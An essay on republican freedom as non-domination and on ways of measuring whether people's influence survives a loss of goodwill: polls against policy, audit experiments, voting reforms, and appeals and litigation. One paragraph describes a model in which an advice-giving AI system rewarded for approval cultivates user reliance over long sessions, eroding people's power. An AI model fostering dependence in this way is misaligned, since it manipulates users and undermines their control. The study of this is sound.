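# Contestation, exit and veto as signs of influence that does not depend on goodwill

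## Influence that does not depend on goodwill

People who live under someone else's power may get what they want because they can make the power-holder (a government, a company, an employer or, lately, an AI system) take account of them. Or they may get it only because the power-holder currently wishes them well, in which case they would lose it all if those wishes changed. These conditions can look the same from the outside for years. Political philosophers have studied the difference mostly under the name of republicanism, a tradition that runs from Roman writers such as Cicero through Machiavelli and seventeenth-century English republicans to a modern revival around the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit.

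The argument rests on two old examples, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* sets out both. In one, a master has a legal right to treat the people he has enslaved as he likes, including by whipping them, but he is mild and mostly leaves them alone. In the other, an empire rules a colony whose inhabitants have no political rights, but for its own reasons it hardly governs them. If freedom just means that nobody interferes with you, which is roughly the "negative liberty" that Isaiah Berlin made famous, then the mild master's slaves are much freer than a cruel master's. On this view, the colony becomes less free if it wins independence and its new government passes many laws. An enslaved man also becomes freer over time if he studies his master's moods and learns to please him.

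Republicans think that these conclusions are wrong, because each confuses how the power-holder is behaving with what the power-holder could do. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that he hated the institution and "not its mere incidents". Joseph Priestley made the same point in 1769 about the lightly governed American colonies when he argued that the power that lets the people of England compel the colonists to pay one penny would also let them take the colonists' last penny. On this view, the colonists and the enslaved both lack non-domination because they are subject to another's uncontrolled power, even if that power is used kindly.

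### From influence to control

Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. Even when every door is open, people can walk through the one they choose only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this standby control, and he finds it in a marriage under laws that give the husband powers his wife does not have, and in a job under laws that let the employer fire anyone at any time. Even if the husband is indulgent and wishes he did not have the power, his wife still depends on his continued goodwill.

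Domination and interference can therefore each occur without the other. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, imagines a traveller who spends too much on impulsive weekends abroad and gives a friend his passport, to be returned only at a week's notice. When the traveller next wants to leave on impulse, the friend refuses to hand it back. The friend is interfering, but on the traveller's own terms, and it would be odd to call the friend his master. A state cannot stand in quite that relation to its citizens, because they did not hire it, there are a great many of them, and they disagree about the terms. They can, he argues, share equally in controlling it, and anyone who asked for more than an equal share would be asking to dominate the rest.

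Pettit (2012), in *Democratic influence*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, says control has two parts, influence and direction. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, repeats Pettit's example of a man who stands in a junction waving his arms. The man influences the traffic by causing chaos, whereas a police officer who does the same also directs it by imposing a pattern.

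*Democratic control*, the chapter that follows (Pettit, 2012), sets three conditions for the influence half and pairs them with arrangements that might secure them. The influence must be individualized, so that each person has a share of it and not merely the public as a mass. Being able to contest decisions individually would give people that share. It must be efficacious, which requires protecting the channels of popular influence from distortion by electoral pressure and private lobbies. It must also be unconditioned, meaning that it doesn't depend on the willingness of the government or any other party to let it work. Subjects have only conditioned influence if their king consults them but could stop. To secure this third condition, Pettit relies on the citizens themselves, who must be disposed to resist.

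Whether influence is unconditioned is the hardest of these to observe. An outsider can read the law to see whether everyone has a vote, and can look at results for signs that the votes count. But nobody can see whether influence would survive a loss of goodwill among those in power until that happens.

Pettit offers a test of how much control is enough, which he calls the tough-luck test. A homeowner who loses money from a zoning decision should be able to regard the loss as bad luck, with no reason to see a hostile will behind it. But people have good reason to think this only if their control over the state is real, so the test presupposes the control that an outside observer would like to verify.

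### Sensitivity and robust influence

A rough measure is easy to write down. Take an outcome that the people concerned might favour or oppose, and hold fixed the power-holder's disposition *d*, meaning what it currently wants, including its goodwill towards them. The sensitivity of the outcome is

$$S(d) = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{people favour it}, d) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{people oppose it}, d)$$

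If a council builds a bypass nine times in ten when residents want one and one time in ten when they don't, the sensitivity is 0.8. A sensitivity of zero means that their wishes make no difference. People can still do well under a ruler with zero sensitivity, if he gives them what is good for them whatever they ask for. The conditional probabilities must describe what would happen if people's preferences changed while the ruler's stayed the same. Otherwise a ruler who happened to share the public's tastes would look responsive even if he ignored what people wanted.

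Robust influence is the lowest value that sensitivity takes over the set *D* of dispositions that the power-holder might plausibly have:

$$R = \min_{d \in D} S(d)$$

Using preferences as the yardstick means taking a side in a dispute among republicans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some republicans consider power controlled when effective and commonly known rules reliably constrain it, while others, including Pettit, want the people affected by it to control it. A ruler bound by strict rules that took no account of anyone's wishes could satisfy the first group but would score zero on this yardstick.

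Sensitivity can also be negative. Ingham found a case in the model that Pettit built to show that popular control is feasible. In the model, public debate gradually produces norms that everyone accepts, and the government may not choose a policy that breaks any of them. Ingham takes two citizens, three policies (*x*, *y* and *z*), and a government that likes *z* best, then *x*, then *y*. Both citizens accept a norm of fair opportunity that rules out *z*, so the government chooses *x*. The second citizen objects because she also holds a meritocratic norm that permits only *y*. She then drops both norms and adopts John Rawls's difference principle (roughly, that inequalities must benefit the worst off), which in the example permits only *x*. She now wants the policy the government has already chosen, but because the two citizens no longer share the fair-opportunity norm, the government switches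 to *z*.

She had *x* while she opposed it and lost it because she came to support it, which is a sensitivity of −1. Ingham proves that under popular control of this kind, either the government is sometimes perverse in this way or one citizen's attitudes determine policy, as a dictator's would. So a power-holder can be under real constraint while the people it rules have no useful influence over it. The same could be true of a power-holder constrained by courts or vetoes.

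### Two rulers

Ruler A is benevolent and answers to nobody. The sensitivity of A's decisions is 0.8 today and would be 0 under a hostile successor. Ruler B pays less attention to people but works under constraints that would also bind the next ruler. The sensitivity of B's decisions is 0.5 today and would be 0.4 under a hostile successor. The last three columns show the average sensitivity for different chances of a hostile successor.

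| | Today | Hostile successor | Lowest value | Average at 10% | Average at 30% | Average at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Ruler B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

A measurement taken today would put A well ahead, but B's lowest value is 0.4 and A's is 0. Their expected sensitivities depend on the probability *p* of a hostile successor. A's is 0.8(1 − *p*) and B's is 0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.4*p*, so the two are equal when *p* is 3/7, or about 43%, and A's is higher when *p* is below that.

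This is awkward for republicans. Someone who cared only about how much rulers will listen on average should choose the benevolent despot even with a two-in-five chance of getting a tyrant next, and that is close to what critics of non-domination have argued. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have each argued that talk of non-domination is only an obscure way of talking about how secure people are against interference. William Paley may have made the argument first, in 1785. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* explains that, on Carter and Kramer's version, how free people are now depends partly on how likely they now are to suffer interference later, whether or not it ever happens. The kindly master is then no longer a problem for their view, because people exposed to arbitrary power are in fact more likely to suffer interference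 in future, so his slaves are already less free than other people. Carter and Kramer were concerned with interference, not responsiveness to preferences, but their reasoning has the same form as the averages in the table.

Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer concede that their position makes interference with the slave a matter of likelihood, a contingent fact that doesn't follow from the concept of slavery. Pettit thinks that this fails to explain why the slave is unfree. People with an exceptionally benevolent master may have good reason to expect very little interference, but they still have a master.

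If the chance of a hostile successor falls from 30% to 10%, ruler A's expected sensitivity rises from 0.56 to 0.72, though A's subjects can do no more than before. A good tutor for the crown prince might be enough to produce this change. Medieval and Renaissance writers produced books of advice on improving rulers, known as "mirrors for princes", and the republican objection is that this was the wrong project. Improving the prince does not raise the lowest value, which rises only when a hostile ruler can get away with less, either because something curbs the ruler's power or because the subjects depend on it less.

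Both camps calculate correctly, but the minimum is the better measure of whether people's influence depends on goodwill. The average needs a value for *p*, which is a forecast of what a ruler or an heir will want, made largely from behaviour that the ruler chooses to show. Because the average already includes the effect of goodwill, it can't show how much influence would remain without it. A person choosing where to live next year, with the succession settled, still has good reason to look at the average. The minimum ignores likelihood and would put B first even if a hostile successor had one chance in a million, which is a serious defect in a guide to action.

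Liberals and republicans may not need to settle this before they look at evidence. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, draws a distinction that he says his earlier critique failed to make clear. The two sides might reach the same verdicts because domination and the interference that liberals care about are the same thing, or because they are separate things that tend to occur together. Even if they only tend to occur together, both sides would benefit from knowing which institutions are associated with less of either.

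### Which dispositions count

Another weakness of the minimum is that it depends on which successors *D* includes. If *D* also included a successor who would jail the judges, B's lowest value would drop to 0 as well, and the two rulers would tie, as would any other pair.

In 2003 the philosopher Gerald Gaus raised a related objection to Pettit, using an example that *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* examines at length. A former Soviet general in Ukraine kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order through the 1990s as a hobby. He never launched one, and Gaus had no idea that he existed. On the republican view, the general made Gaus less free, and Gaus became freer the day the general gave the missiles away. Gaus grants that he was less secure than he thought, but he finds it absurd to say that he was less free.

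Pettit limits the range of possibilities that count with a rule he calls bounded probabilism. If somebody already has the power to interfere, any use they might make of it counts, however improbable, but if they would first have to acquire the power, only reasonably likely threats count. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* also excludes some possibilities altogether, such as a world with different laws of nature, a substantially different human psychology, or a rapid revolution that nobody foresaw. It accepts that the general is a real source of unfreedom, since he already has the missiles, and treats him as a symptom of the lack of an institution to watch the weapons, which should have existed.

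The rule gives rough but usable guidance for the two rulers. A sitting ruler's change of heart always counts. A hostile heir to the same office arguably counts too, because the powers of the office already exist. A colonel who would first have to stage a coup counts only if a coup is reasonably likely. Republican writers often don't specify how wide the range is, and a figure for robust influence means little without a list of the dispositions it covers.

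### Three proxies and two mistakes about power

Because researchers cannot install a hostile ruler to test whether people would keep their influence, they can look for a proxy, an observable feature that stands in for something they cannot observe. The obvious candidates are features that should still work without goodwill: contestation, credible exit and veto. Contestation means challenging a decision before a body that can change it. Credible exit means having an alternative good enough that a person treated badly would take it rather than stay. A veto is the power to stop a decision from taking effect, whether or not the power-holder agrees.

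The kindly master's slaves cannot appeal against him, leave him or refuse him. The approach is attractive because an observer could establish this without knowing anything about the master's character. Pettit recommends similar legal protections for people in weak positions. These protections let spouses seek divorce, workers form unions and consumers bring class actions, and each gives the weaker party a way to act that does not depend on the stronger party's goodwill.

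Such features may not be good evidence of robust influence. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss named two mistakes about power. The exercise fallacy is mistaking power for its exercise, such as concluding that a union could not call a strike because it never had. The vehicle fallacy is mistaking power for the resources that give rise to it, such as measuring a country's strength by the number of tanks it has without checking whether it has fuel for them.

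Direct measures, which estimate sensitivity from how outcomes respond to actual changes in preferences, risk the exercise fallacy because they measure the influence people have under the power-holder's current disposition. Ruler A would score 0.8, and nothing in the score would show that this influence depends on the ruler's goodwill. The enslaved man who has learned to handle his master would score higher every year, but he could lose that influence when the master died and the estate passed to a brother.

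Using proxies risks the vehicle fallacy. A right of appeal may lead to a court whose judges the ruler can dismiss. A veto may belong to someone who owes their job to the ruler. A right to leave does little for people who could only enter other dominating regimes, as Pettit says of citizens who might move between states. In each case the right exists in law (*de jure*), and a researcher would be correct to tick it off on a list, but in practice (*de facto*) its holders would be no better placed against a hostile ruler than ruler A's subjects are.

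## Measuring directly how outcomes respond to preferences

Proxies would be unnecessary if researchers could measure sensitivity directly and well enough. Political scientists have tried to do this by comparing past policies with opinion polls, writing to officials, and studying what happened when a new voting machine made more people's votes count.

### Comparing policies with opinion polls

The most common design starts with a long list of proposed policies that varied in popularity with some group of people. Researchers record whether the government adopted each one and estimate how much the group's support raises the chance of adoption. Nobody's preferences have to change during the study, because researchers use differences in support between proposals in place of changes in support for a single proposal.

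*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) applied this design to 1,779 national survey questions asked in the United States between 1981 and 2002. Each question asked whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy, and Gilens and his assistants checked whether the change happened within four years. For each proposal, Gilens estimated support at the 50th income percentile, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th, to represent economic elites. A third variable compared the number of powerful interest groups on each side. The coefficients below show how strongly each group's position was associated with adoption, first on its own and then with the other groups' positions held constant.

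| | Each group alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens appear influential when their preferences are considered alone, but when the model includes the other groups, their coefficient falls to 0.03, with a standard error of 0.08, so it could easily be zero. If the other groups are neutral, a proposal has a predicted 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent people favour it and a 45% chance when four in five do. This difference of 0.27 is a rough counterpart of the sensitivity defined earlier. For average citizens, the predicted chance stays near 30% regardless of how many favour the proposal.

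Average citizens still got what they wanted fairly often, because the affluent tended to want it too. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". On their account, average citizens are like people whose ruler happens to share their tastes, except that here the ruler heeds richer people who happen to share them.

### When groups agree

Across the proposals, support at the 50th percentile and support at the 90th have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in exact proportion. When two groups agree this closely, the evidence about which of them the government follows comes from the few proposals on which they differ, and small polling errors can change the result. Some of the agreement may also be error, since an odd sample or a badly worded question can push both groups' answers the same way. According to a critical review by Bashir (2015), Gilens and Page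 attributed 17% of the shared variation to such error, and correcting for it lowered the correlation to 0.78.

Bashir thought even 0.78 was too high for the method to be reliable. He generated artificial datasets in which average citizens had a true coefficient of 0.41, more than half that of the affluent, and ran a similar regression on them. In more than 20% of the datasets, the regression estimated the coefficient for average citizens at essentially zero.

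Bashir's simulation has a serious fault. He kept only the datasets in which each group's position, taken alone, was about as closely related to policy as in the real data, and discarded roughly 19 out of every 20. In the ones he kept, average citizens happened to matter unusually little. When the simulation keeps every dataset and leaves the outcome as a continuous number instead of a yes or no, fewer than 1% give a near-zero estimate for average citizens. Overlap between two variables makes the estimates less precise without pushing them in either direction, and a standard error of 0.08 is small enough to tell 0.03 from 0.76.

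Bashir's simpler counts are harder to dismiss. He found 185 cases in which average citizens and the affluent were on opposite sides, and average citizens got their way in 47% of them. Gilens and Page's claim that citizens who disagree with economic elites or organized interests "generally lose" is too strong. *When Do the Rich Win*, a conference paper, also reports that when the rich and the middle disagreed, the rich won more often, but not significantly so. Its evidence suggests that what inequality there is comes mostly from the power to block policies.

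A win rate doesn't measure influence, though. The American system favours the status quo. In Gilens and Page's data, even proposals that 80% of the public supported became policy only about 43% of the time. Average citizens were also more likely than the affluent to prefer the status quo when the two disagreed. If a government listened to nobody and adopted 30% of proposals at random, any group that opposed every proposal would have a 70% win rate.

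### Losing little and influencing little

Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that groups can also agree on which policies they support most, even when their levels of support differ. Suppose that 72% of middle-income people want more school funding and 52% want a higher minimum wage, while among richer people the figures are 60% and 40%. The groups are 12 points apart on each policy, but both support school funding more than a higher minimum wage. A government that listened only to richer people would therefore still start with the policy that middle-income people supported most.

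Something like this seems to have been common. On the 18% of questions where the two groups differed by more than ten points, their levels of support still correlated at 0.68. Enns recalculated the predictions as if policy had ignored the affluent and followed the middle as closely as Gilens thought it followed the affluent. About two-thirds of the new predictions fell within the margin of error of the old ones.

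Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that influence and agreement are different things. He also calculated that the affluent were twice as likely to see the policies they strongly favoured adopted. According to Enns (2015) in *Reconsidering the Middle*, this comparison covers only 5.1% of the data, and equal treatment on those proposals would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

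Enns may well be right that the middle class lost little. But if Gilens's estimates are correct, the middle class was lucky, and would have lost more if the affluent had changed their minds. Gilens was therefore trying to measure the right quantity for assessing robust influence, though it is much less clear that he succeeded.

### Four proposals

In earlier work, Gilens used a simpler method, looking only at proposals on which two income groups differed by more than ten points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (Enns, 2026) shows that this method can make a group look powerless even when policy does respond to it, although it seems an obvious way around the problem of agreement. An invented example with four proposals shows how this can happen.

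| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| 3 | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 70% | 50% | 35% |

The affluent like proposals 1 and 2 more than the poor do. Between these two proposals, an extra 20 points of support from the poor goes with an extra 10 points in the chance of adoption. The same is true between proposals 3 and 4, which the poor like more than the affluent do. But someone who looks only at support among the poor will see no influence, because proposals with 30%, 50% and 70% support all have an average chance of 35%. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

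At least two accounts fit these numbers perfectly. The government may follow only the affluent, since the chance of adoption rises steadily with their support. Or it may give the two groups equal weight, while the proposals that the affluent prefer get an extra 10 points in their chance of adoption for some other reason, such as business backing. More polling on these four proposals could not show which account is right.

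Enns found the same ambiguity in the real data. He simulated 1,000 datasets in which policy responded equally to people at the 10th and 90th income percentiles. Gilens's method typically gave a coefficient of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens had published. Enns could remove the paradox by trimming the data so that the two sets of proposals had the same spread of support. But with the trimmed data, the coefficients were roughly 0.3 for both groups in every version of the simulation, including one in which only the affluent mattered and one in which only the poor did. He concludes that the groups' preferences are too alike for anyone to tell from these data whether policy responds to the poor.

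The regression that produced the 0.03 uses all the proposals, not only those where groups differ. Its weakness is the correction for polling error. Enns reports that the results change with the assumed size of that error, which nobody can know, and he thinks Gilens's figure for it is almost certainly too high. This is a better objection than Bashir's simulation because errors shared by two variables, unlike ordinary overlap between them, can bias the estimates in a particular direction.

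Proposals pass more often when the affluent like them more than the poor do, but it isn't obvious how to interpret this. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), a blogger asks Enns whether, given this pattern, Gilens's conclusions are so wrong. Enns answers that if it is an advantage, it works by a completely different mechanism. His article gives the example of a 1986 proposal to cut spending on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. It had 17% support among the affluent and 6% among the poor, so it belongs with the proposals that pass more often. But 83% of the affluent opposed it, so a better chance of passing would hardly be an advantage to them.

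Enns also ran a regression for the public as a whole, so he didn't have to separate income groups. He estimated coefficients of 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, on a different scale from the table of Gilens and Page's results. The difference between the two coefficients is small enough to be chance. Public opinion therefore probably has some influence, though this regression, like Gilens and Page's, can't rule out that officials simply agreed with the public.

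### Writing to officials

An experimenter can avoid both kinds of coincidence by deciding at random which official receives which message. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, did this with county governments across China, most of whose leaders don't face competitive elections. The researchers posted requests for government help on the counties' websites, writing as citizens in economic hardship.

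The requests were the same except for what the writer added. Some writers threatened to organize collective action with other people in the same position, some threatened to complain to higher levels of government, and others described themselves as loyal, long-standing members of the Communist Party. A control group added nothing. The researchers recorded whether each county replied and whether it did so in public.

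Many counties answered even the plain request, so their officials responded somewhat to what citizens wanted without being under democratic control. Either threat made a reply considerably more likely, but claiming party loyalty made no clear difference. The threat of collective action also made officials more likely to reply publicly.

The experiment doesn't strictly estimate sensitivity as defined earlier, which would require some writers to want one thing and others to want the opposite. All the writers wanted the same thing, and the experiment varied how much ignoring them might harm the official. This makes the result more useful for judging robust influence. Kindness could explain a reply to a plain request, but not why a threat makes a reply more likely, because the writers were all equally needy.

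The influence still depends on the goodwill, or at least the priorities, of the county officials' superiors. A threat to complain to them works only if they would hold complaints against the county. A threat of protest works if a local official expects trouble from superiors when people gather in the street, and it would stop working if those superiors preferred arrests to replies. The citizens are better placed than if they relied on the county official's conscience, but they are still like Pettit's subjects, whose king consults them and could stop. A reply is also a small concession, and may be a polite way of refusing the help.

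### Changing whose votes count

Voters in Brazil used to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. Many people with little schooling had the legal right to vote but left the ballot blank or filled it in wrongly, so their votes did not count. Brazil then phased in electronic machines with a number pad and a photograph of the candidate, which made mistakes less likely.

Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, treated the rollout of voting machines as a natural experiment, meaning a change that wasn't made for research but sorted places almost as a researcher might have. In the 1998 election, only municipalities above a certain number of registered voters used the machines. Municipalities just above the cutoff should otherwise have been much like those just below it, so a sudden jump at the cutoff in the share of ballots that counted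 is good evidence of the machines' effect. Fujiwara found a large jump, mainly because the votes of less educated people now counted.

He compared state budgets to see how policy changed. The machines spread at different speeds across states because the share of voters living in municipalities above the cutoff varied. As the machines spread, state spending shifted towards public health care, which poorer Brazilians rely on most. Mothers with little education made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies, but he found no such effect among more educated mothers.

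In this design, people's preferences stay roughly the same while the number of votes behind them changes. Fujiwara estimates how far policy moves when the votes of a group that officials could safely neglect start to count, without having to work out whether poor and rich voters happened to agree. The evidence on budgets is weaker than the evidence on ballots because it assumes that nothing else raised health spending in the same states at the same time, whereas the comparison at the cutoff needs only that towns just above and just below it were similar.

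It is also hard to tell how the new votes had their effect. Sitting politicians may have changed course to win them, which would be sensitivity in the sense used here. Or the new voters may have changed the power-holder's disposition by electing different politicians who already cared more about clinics. The difference matters little to the mothers, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know how an unsympathetic governor would behave. In either case, the machines had an effect that a generous governor could not have produced by spending more on clinics, because the votes would still count under the next governor as long as elections continued and the count stayed honest.

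### Different rulers, anticipated reactions and missing issues

All these estimates describe how sensitive outcomes were to preferences under the officials and institutions of the time. Gilens and Page's surveys run from 1981 to 2002, so their coefficients combine several presidents and many congresses. At best, they give the average sensitivity across the dispositions officials happened to have, not the lowest.

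A subset of the same data suggests how much the results can depend on who is in office. For survey questions from 1999 to 2002, Enns compared strong Republicans with strong Democrats, whose preferences overlap much less than those of rich and middle-income people. The coefficient was 0.79 for strong Republicans and a statistically insignificant 0.10 for strong Democrats. Republicans held most of the power in Washington when the government was deciding on these proposals. The coefficient for strong Republicans might therefore show that they had influence, or only that people who already agreed with them were in charge. Treating it as a measure of lasting power would repeat the exercise fallacy.

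Sensitivity can also change while the power-holder's preferences stay the same. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) illustrates this with a mathematical model of an AI system that can only give advice. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability *ε* and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Some messages encourage reliance, so *ε* grows with use and fades with disuse. Following Pettit's idea of non-domination, Oberman measures a person's power by what they could still secure for themselves against the worst messages the system might send, and this power falls as *ε* rises.

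If a system is rewarded for approval in each round, cultivating reliance benefits it only when the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example, the system's best strategy never includes cultivation when sessions last fifteen rounds, but does when they last sixteen. An auditor who measured *ε* once, at deployment, would miss this. The result comes from a deliberately simple model, not from observations of people using AI, so it can't show how often this happens. But it does show that measurements may need to be repeated over time even when nobody expects the power-holder to turn hostile.

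Influence by anticipation is even harder to detect. If a council never proposes closing a library because it expects to lose the next election over it, the residents have got exactly what they wanted, but a study of how the council treats proposals would miss their influence. The political scientist David Truman thought that officials behave this way even towards groups that don't yet exist, because such groups would form if anyone seriously harmed their interests. Gilens and Page found no sign that such anticipation brought policy into line with what average citizens wanted, but they could study only proposals that pollsters had asked about. They also admit that they cannot test whether politicians act on the judgement they expect voters to make later, when that differs from what voters tell pollsters now.

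Expectations also distort the record because groups choose which issues to contest. Gilens and Page describe research by Mark Smith on 2,364 issues where the United States Chamber of Commerce took a public stand. Its success rate seems to have been fairly high, but treating that rate as a measure of influence requires assuming that the Chamber's chances of winning did not affect which stands it took.

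The choice of issues limits all of these designs. Gilens and Page's list is broader than what Congress debates, so it includes ideas that politicians refused to consider, although the data don't distinguish these from ideas they considered and rejected. It still leaves out whatever pollsters thought too minor or obscure to ask about, such as a tax break for one or two companies. In the Chinese experiment the researchers chose the request, and a county that answers questions about hardship might ignore one about its own leaders' corruption. The Brazilian evidence concerns spending on public services that state governments already provided. A power-holder could keep the few issues it cares about most off the agenda and be very responsive on all the others.

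People's preferences may not be entirely their own. Interest groups and politicians work hard to shape opinion, which Gilens and Page think might help explain why rich and average citizens agree so often. Enns raises a similar possibility, that political messages are so uniform, or power so entrenched, that people who would gain most from government help don't think of their own interests when answering polls. A government that had shaped people's preferences could then score well on sensitivity by satisfying them.

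## Contesting a decision

When someone challenges a decision and gets it reversed, shared preferences can't explain the outcome, because the original decision leaves little doubt that the power-holder wanted something else. Comparing polls with policies can't rule out that explanation.

Pettit put contestation at the centre of his theory of democracy in *Republicanism* (1997). He argued that government actions should be able to survive popular challenge, and that this matters more than whether they began as the people's will. Barros, in *O modelo de democracia contestatória de Philip Pettit*, counts this "contestatory democracy" among the most innovative parts of the republican revival. Pettit set three conditions for it. People need a basis for contestation, so officials must decide on grounds that others can examine and dispute. People also need a channel for objecting, and a forum that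 hears their objections and responds to them. Il Sole 24 Ore's *When a majority is not enough* describes such a democracy as deliberative, inclusive and responsive.

Pettit (2024) lists contestation beside disciplinary devices, which constrain a government from within, and selectional devices, such as elections. He does not treat contestation as sufficient on its own. He also allows proxies to contest on citizens' behalf.

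### Six links

Each of the three conditions breaks down into smaller ones that are easier to check. A basis for contestation requires notice and reasons. A claimant can't object if she never learns that an official has cut her benefit because of a wrong address, and if she learns of the cut but not the cause, she has to guess what to dispute. A channel requires standing, meaning the legal right to bring a challenge. She must also be able to bear the fees, the lost working days and whatever the official might do to her afterwards. Proxies such as an association or an ombudsman can sometimes bring a case that she could not.

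The forum has to be independent of the power-holder and able to order a remedy that changes the decision, and the power-holder has to comply. A forum can also exist in law but do nothing. Il Sole 24 Ore describes how the Italian parliamentary commission that supervises RAI, the public broadcaster, spent months unable to elect a chair, with some sittings short of a quorum. The commission is an oversight body, not a court, but a tribunal with unfilled seats would fail in the same way, and a researcher who checked only for its founding statute would miss the failure.

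### A thousand wrong decisions

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions in a year, where "wrong" means that an impartial and fully informed forum would reverse them. People notice 80% of the errors and challenge 10% of those they notice. The tribunal upholds 60% of the challenges, and the agency obeys 90% of the rulings. For each of these shares, the last column of the table shows how many errors the agency would correct if that share alone rose to 100%.

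| Stage | Share that gets through | Decisions left | Corrected if this share were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person notices the error | 80% | 800 | 54 |
| The person challenges it | 10% | 80 | 432 |
| The tribunal upholds the challenge | 60% | 48 | 72 |
| The agency obeys | 90% | 43 | 48 |

The agency could truthfully report that most challenges succeed and that it nearly always obeys the tribunal, yet it would have corrected only about 43 errors out of 1,000. Perfect judges would raise that to 72. Persuading everyone who notices an error to challenge it would raise it to 432, if the tribunal could handle ten times the work. In this example, an assessment that looks only at the tribunal's quality examines a step where improvement would gain little.

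The calculation gives every error equal weight, which makes the agency look better than it should if the five rulings it ignored were the ones it cared about most.

A wrong decision stands if the people affected accept it. On the same figures, if they oppose it, the agency corrects it with a probability of about 0.043, so contesting a decision after it is made contributes a sensitivity of about 0.04.

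Whether influence is robust depends on how these shares would change under someone worse. Suppose a hostile director took over the agency and left every rule as it was. She might send vaguer letters, so that people noticed only 40% of the errors. Claimants might be afraid of her, so that only 5% of those who noticed brought a challenge. If she filled vacancies on the tribunal with friends who upheld 30% of challenges, and the agency obeyed half of the rulings, corrections would fall from 43 to 3. No single change would look like abolishing a right of appeal, and a researcher who compared the statutes before and after would find no difference.

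### Decisions that officials never take

The count leaves out the errors that officials avoid because they expect a challenge. If the agency would have made 1,500 wrong decisions without the tribunal instead of 1,000, the tribunal has prevented 500 and corrected 43, and nearly all its effect is missing from the case record. A court that hears few cases may therefore be very effective, or it may be one that everybody has given up on.

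At these rates, reversal alone is unlikely to deter officials much. An official who gains something from each wrong decision, and loses it only when the agency corrects the decision, keeps the gain about 957 times in 1,000. To make wrong decisions unprofitable on average, each correction would have to bring a further penalty of about 22 times the gain. Publicity, damages or a blocked promotion might amount to such a penalty, but readers could not tell from the case record whether they did.

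Fear of challenge can also stop good decisions. A housing inspector may leave a rich landlord alone because the landlord always appeals, while the tenants next door never do. This is influence, and some of it may survive a change of inspector, but only people who can credibly threaten to litigate have it. The best way to measure deterrence is probably to introduce a right of appeal in some places before others and compare initial decisions, much as Fujiwara compared Brazilian states as the voting machines spread.

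### Which disputes reach a hearing

The disputes that reach a hearing are rarely typical, so success rates would mislead even if nobody changed their behaviour for fear of a court. The standard explanation comes from George Priest and Benjamin Klein's 1984 article *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* reviews their model and four decades of work on it.

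Priest and Klein place every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of what the law requires. The legal standard is a point on the line. The plaintiff wins every case on one side of it and loses every case on the other. Neither party knows exactly where their own dispute lies, so each makes an estimate with some random error, and they go to trial when

$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J}$$

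Here *P<sub>p</sub>* and *P<sub>d</sub>* are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win. *C* and *S* are the total costs of a trial and of settling, and *J* is the sum at stake. If both sides expect the same result, they can save money by settling. A trial happens when the plaintiff is so much more optimistic than the defendant that no settlement would be acceptable to both.

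The two sides are most likely to disagree widely about the plaintiff's chance of winning when the case is close. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly at the legal standard, while the defendant places it one standard deviation further towards innocence. The plaintiff would then put the chance of a plaintiff win at 50% and the defendant would put it at 16%, a gap of 34 points. If both placed the case two standard deviations further in the defendant's favour, their estimates would be 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of about 2 points. If settling would save a fifth of the sum at stake, the parties would go to trial in the first case and settle in the second.

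The disputes that reach trial therefore cluster around the legal standard, wherever it is set. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the plaintiffs' success rate approaches 50%. At that limit, the model implies that plaintiffs could win as often in a court that condemned only outrageous abuses as in one that held officials to every detail of the law, because people would bring different cases to each.

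The 50% prediction has not held up well. Most studies find other rates, though Klerman and Lee point out that many of them don't test the prediction properly, since it assumes equal stakes and very accurate estimates. There is strong support for the more basic claim that tried cases are not a random sample. In one study of medical malpractice, experts read the files of both settled and tried claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Another study looked at private prosecutions in thirteenth-century England, where judges began taking jury verdicts even in cases the parties had already settled. The rate of guilty verdicts in one group, either the settled or the unsettled cases, was more than twice the rate in the other. A study of New York injury cases found little sign of selection, but that result is unusual.

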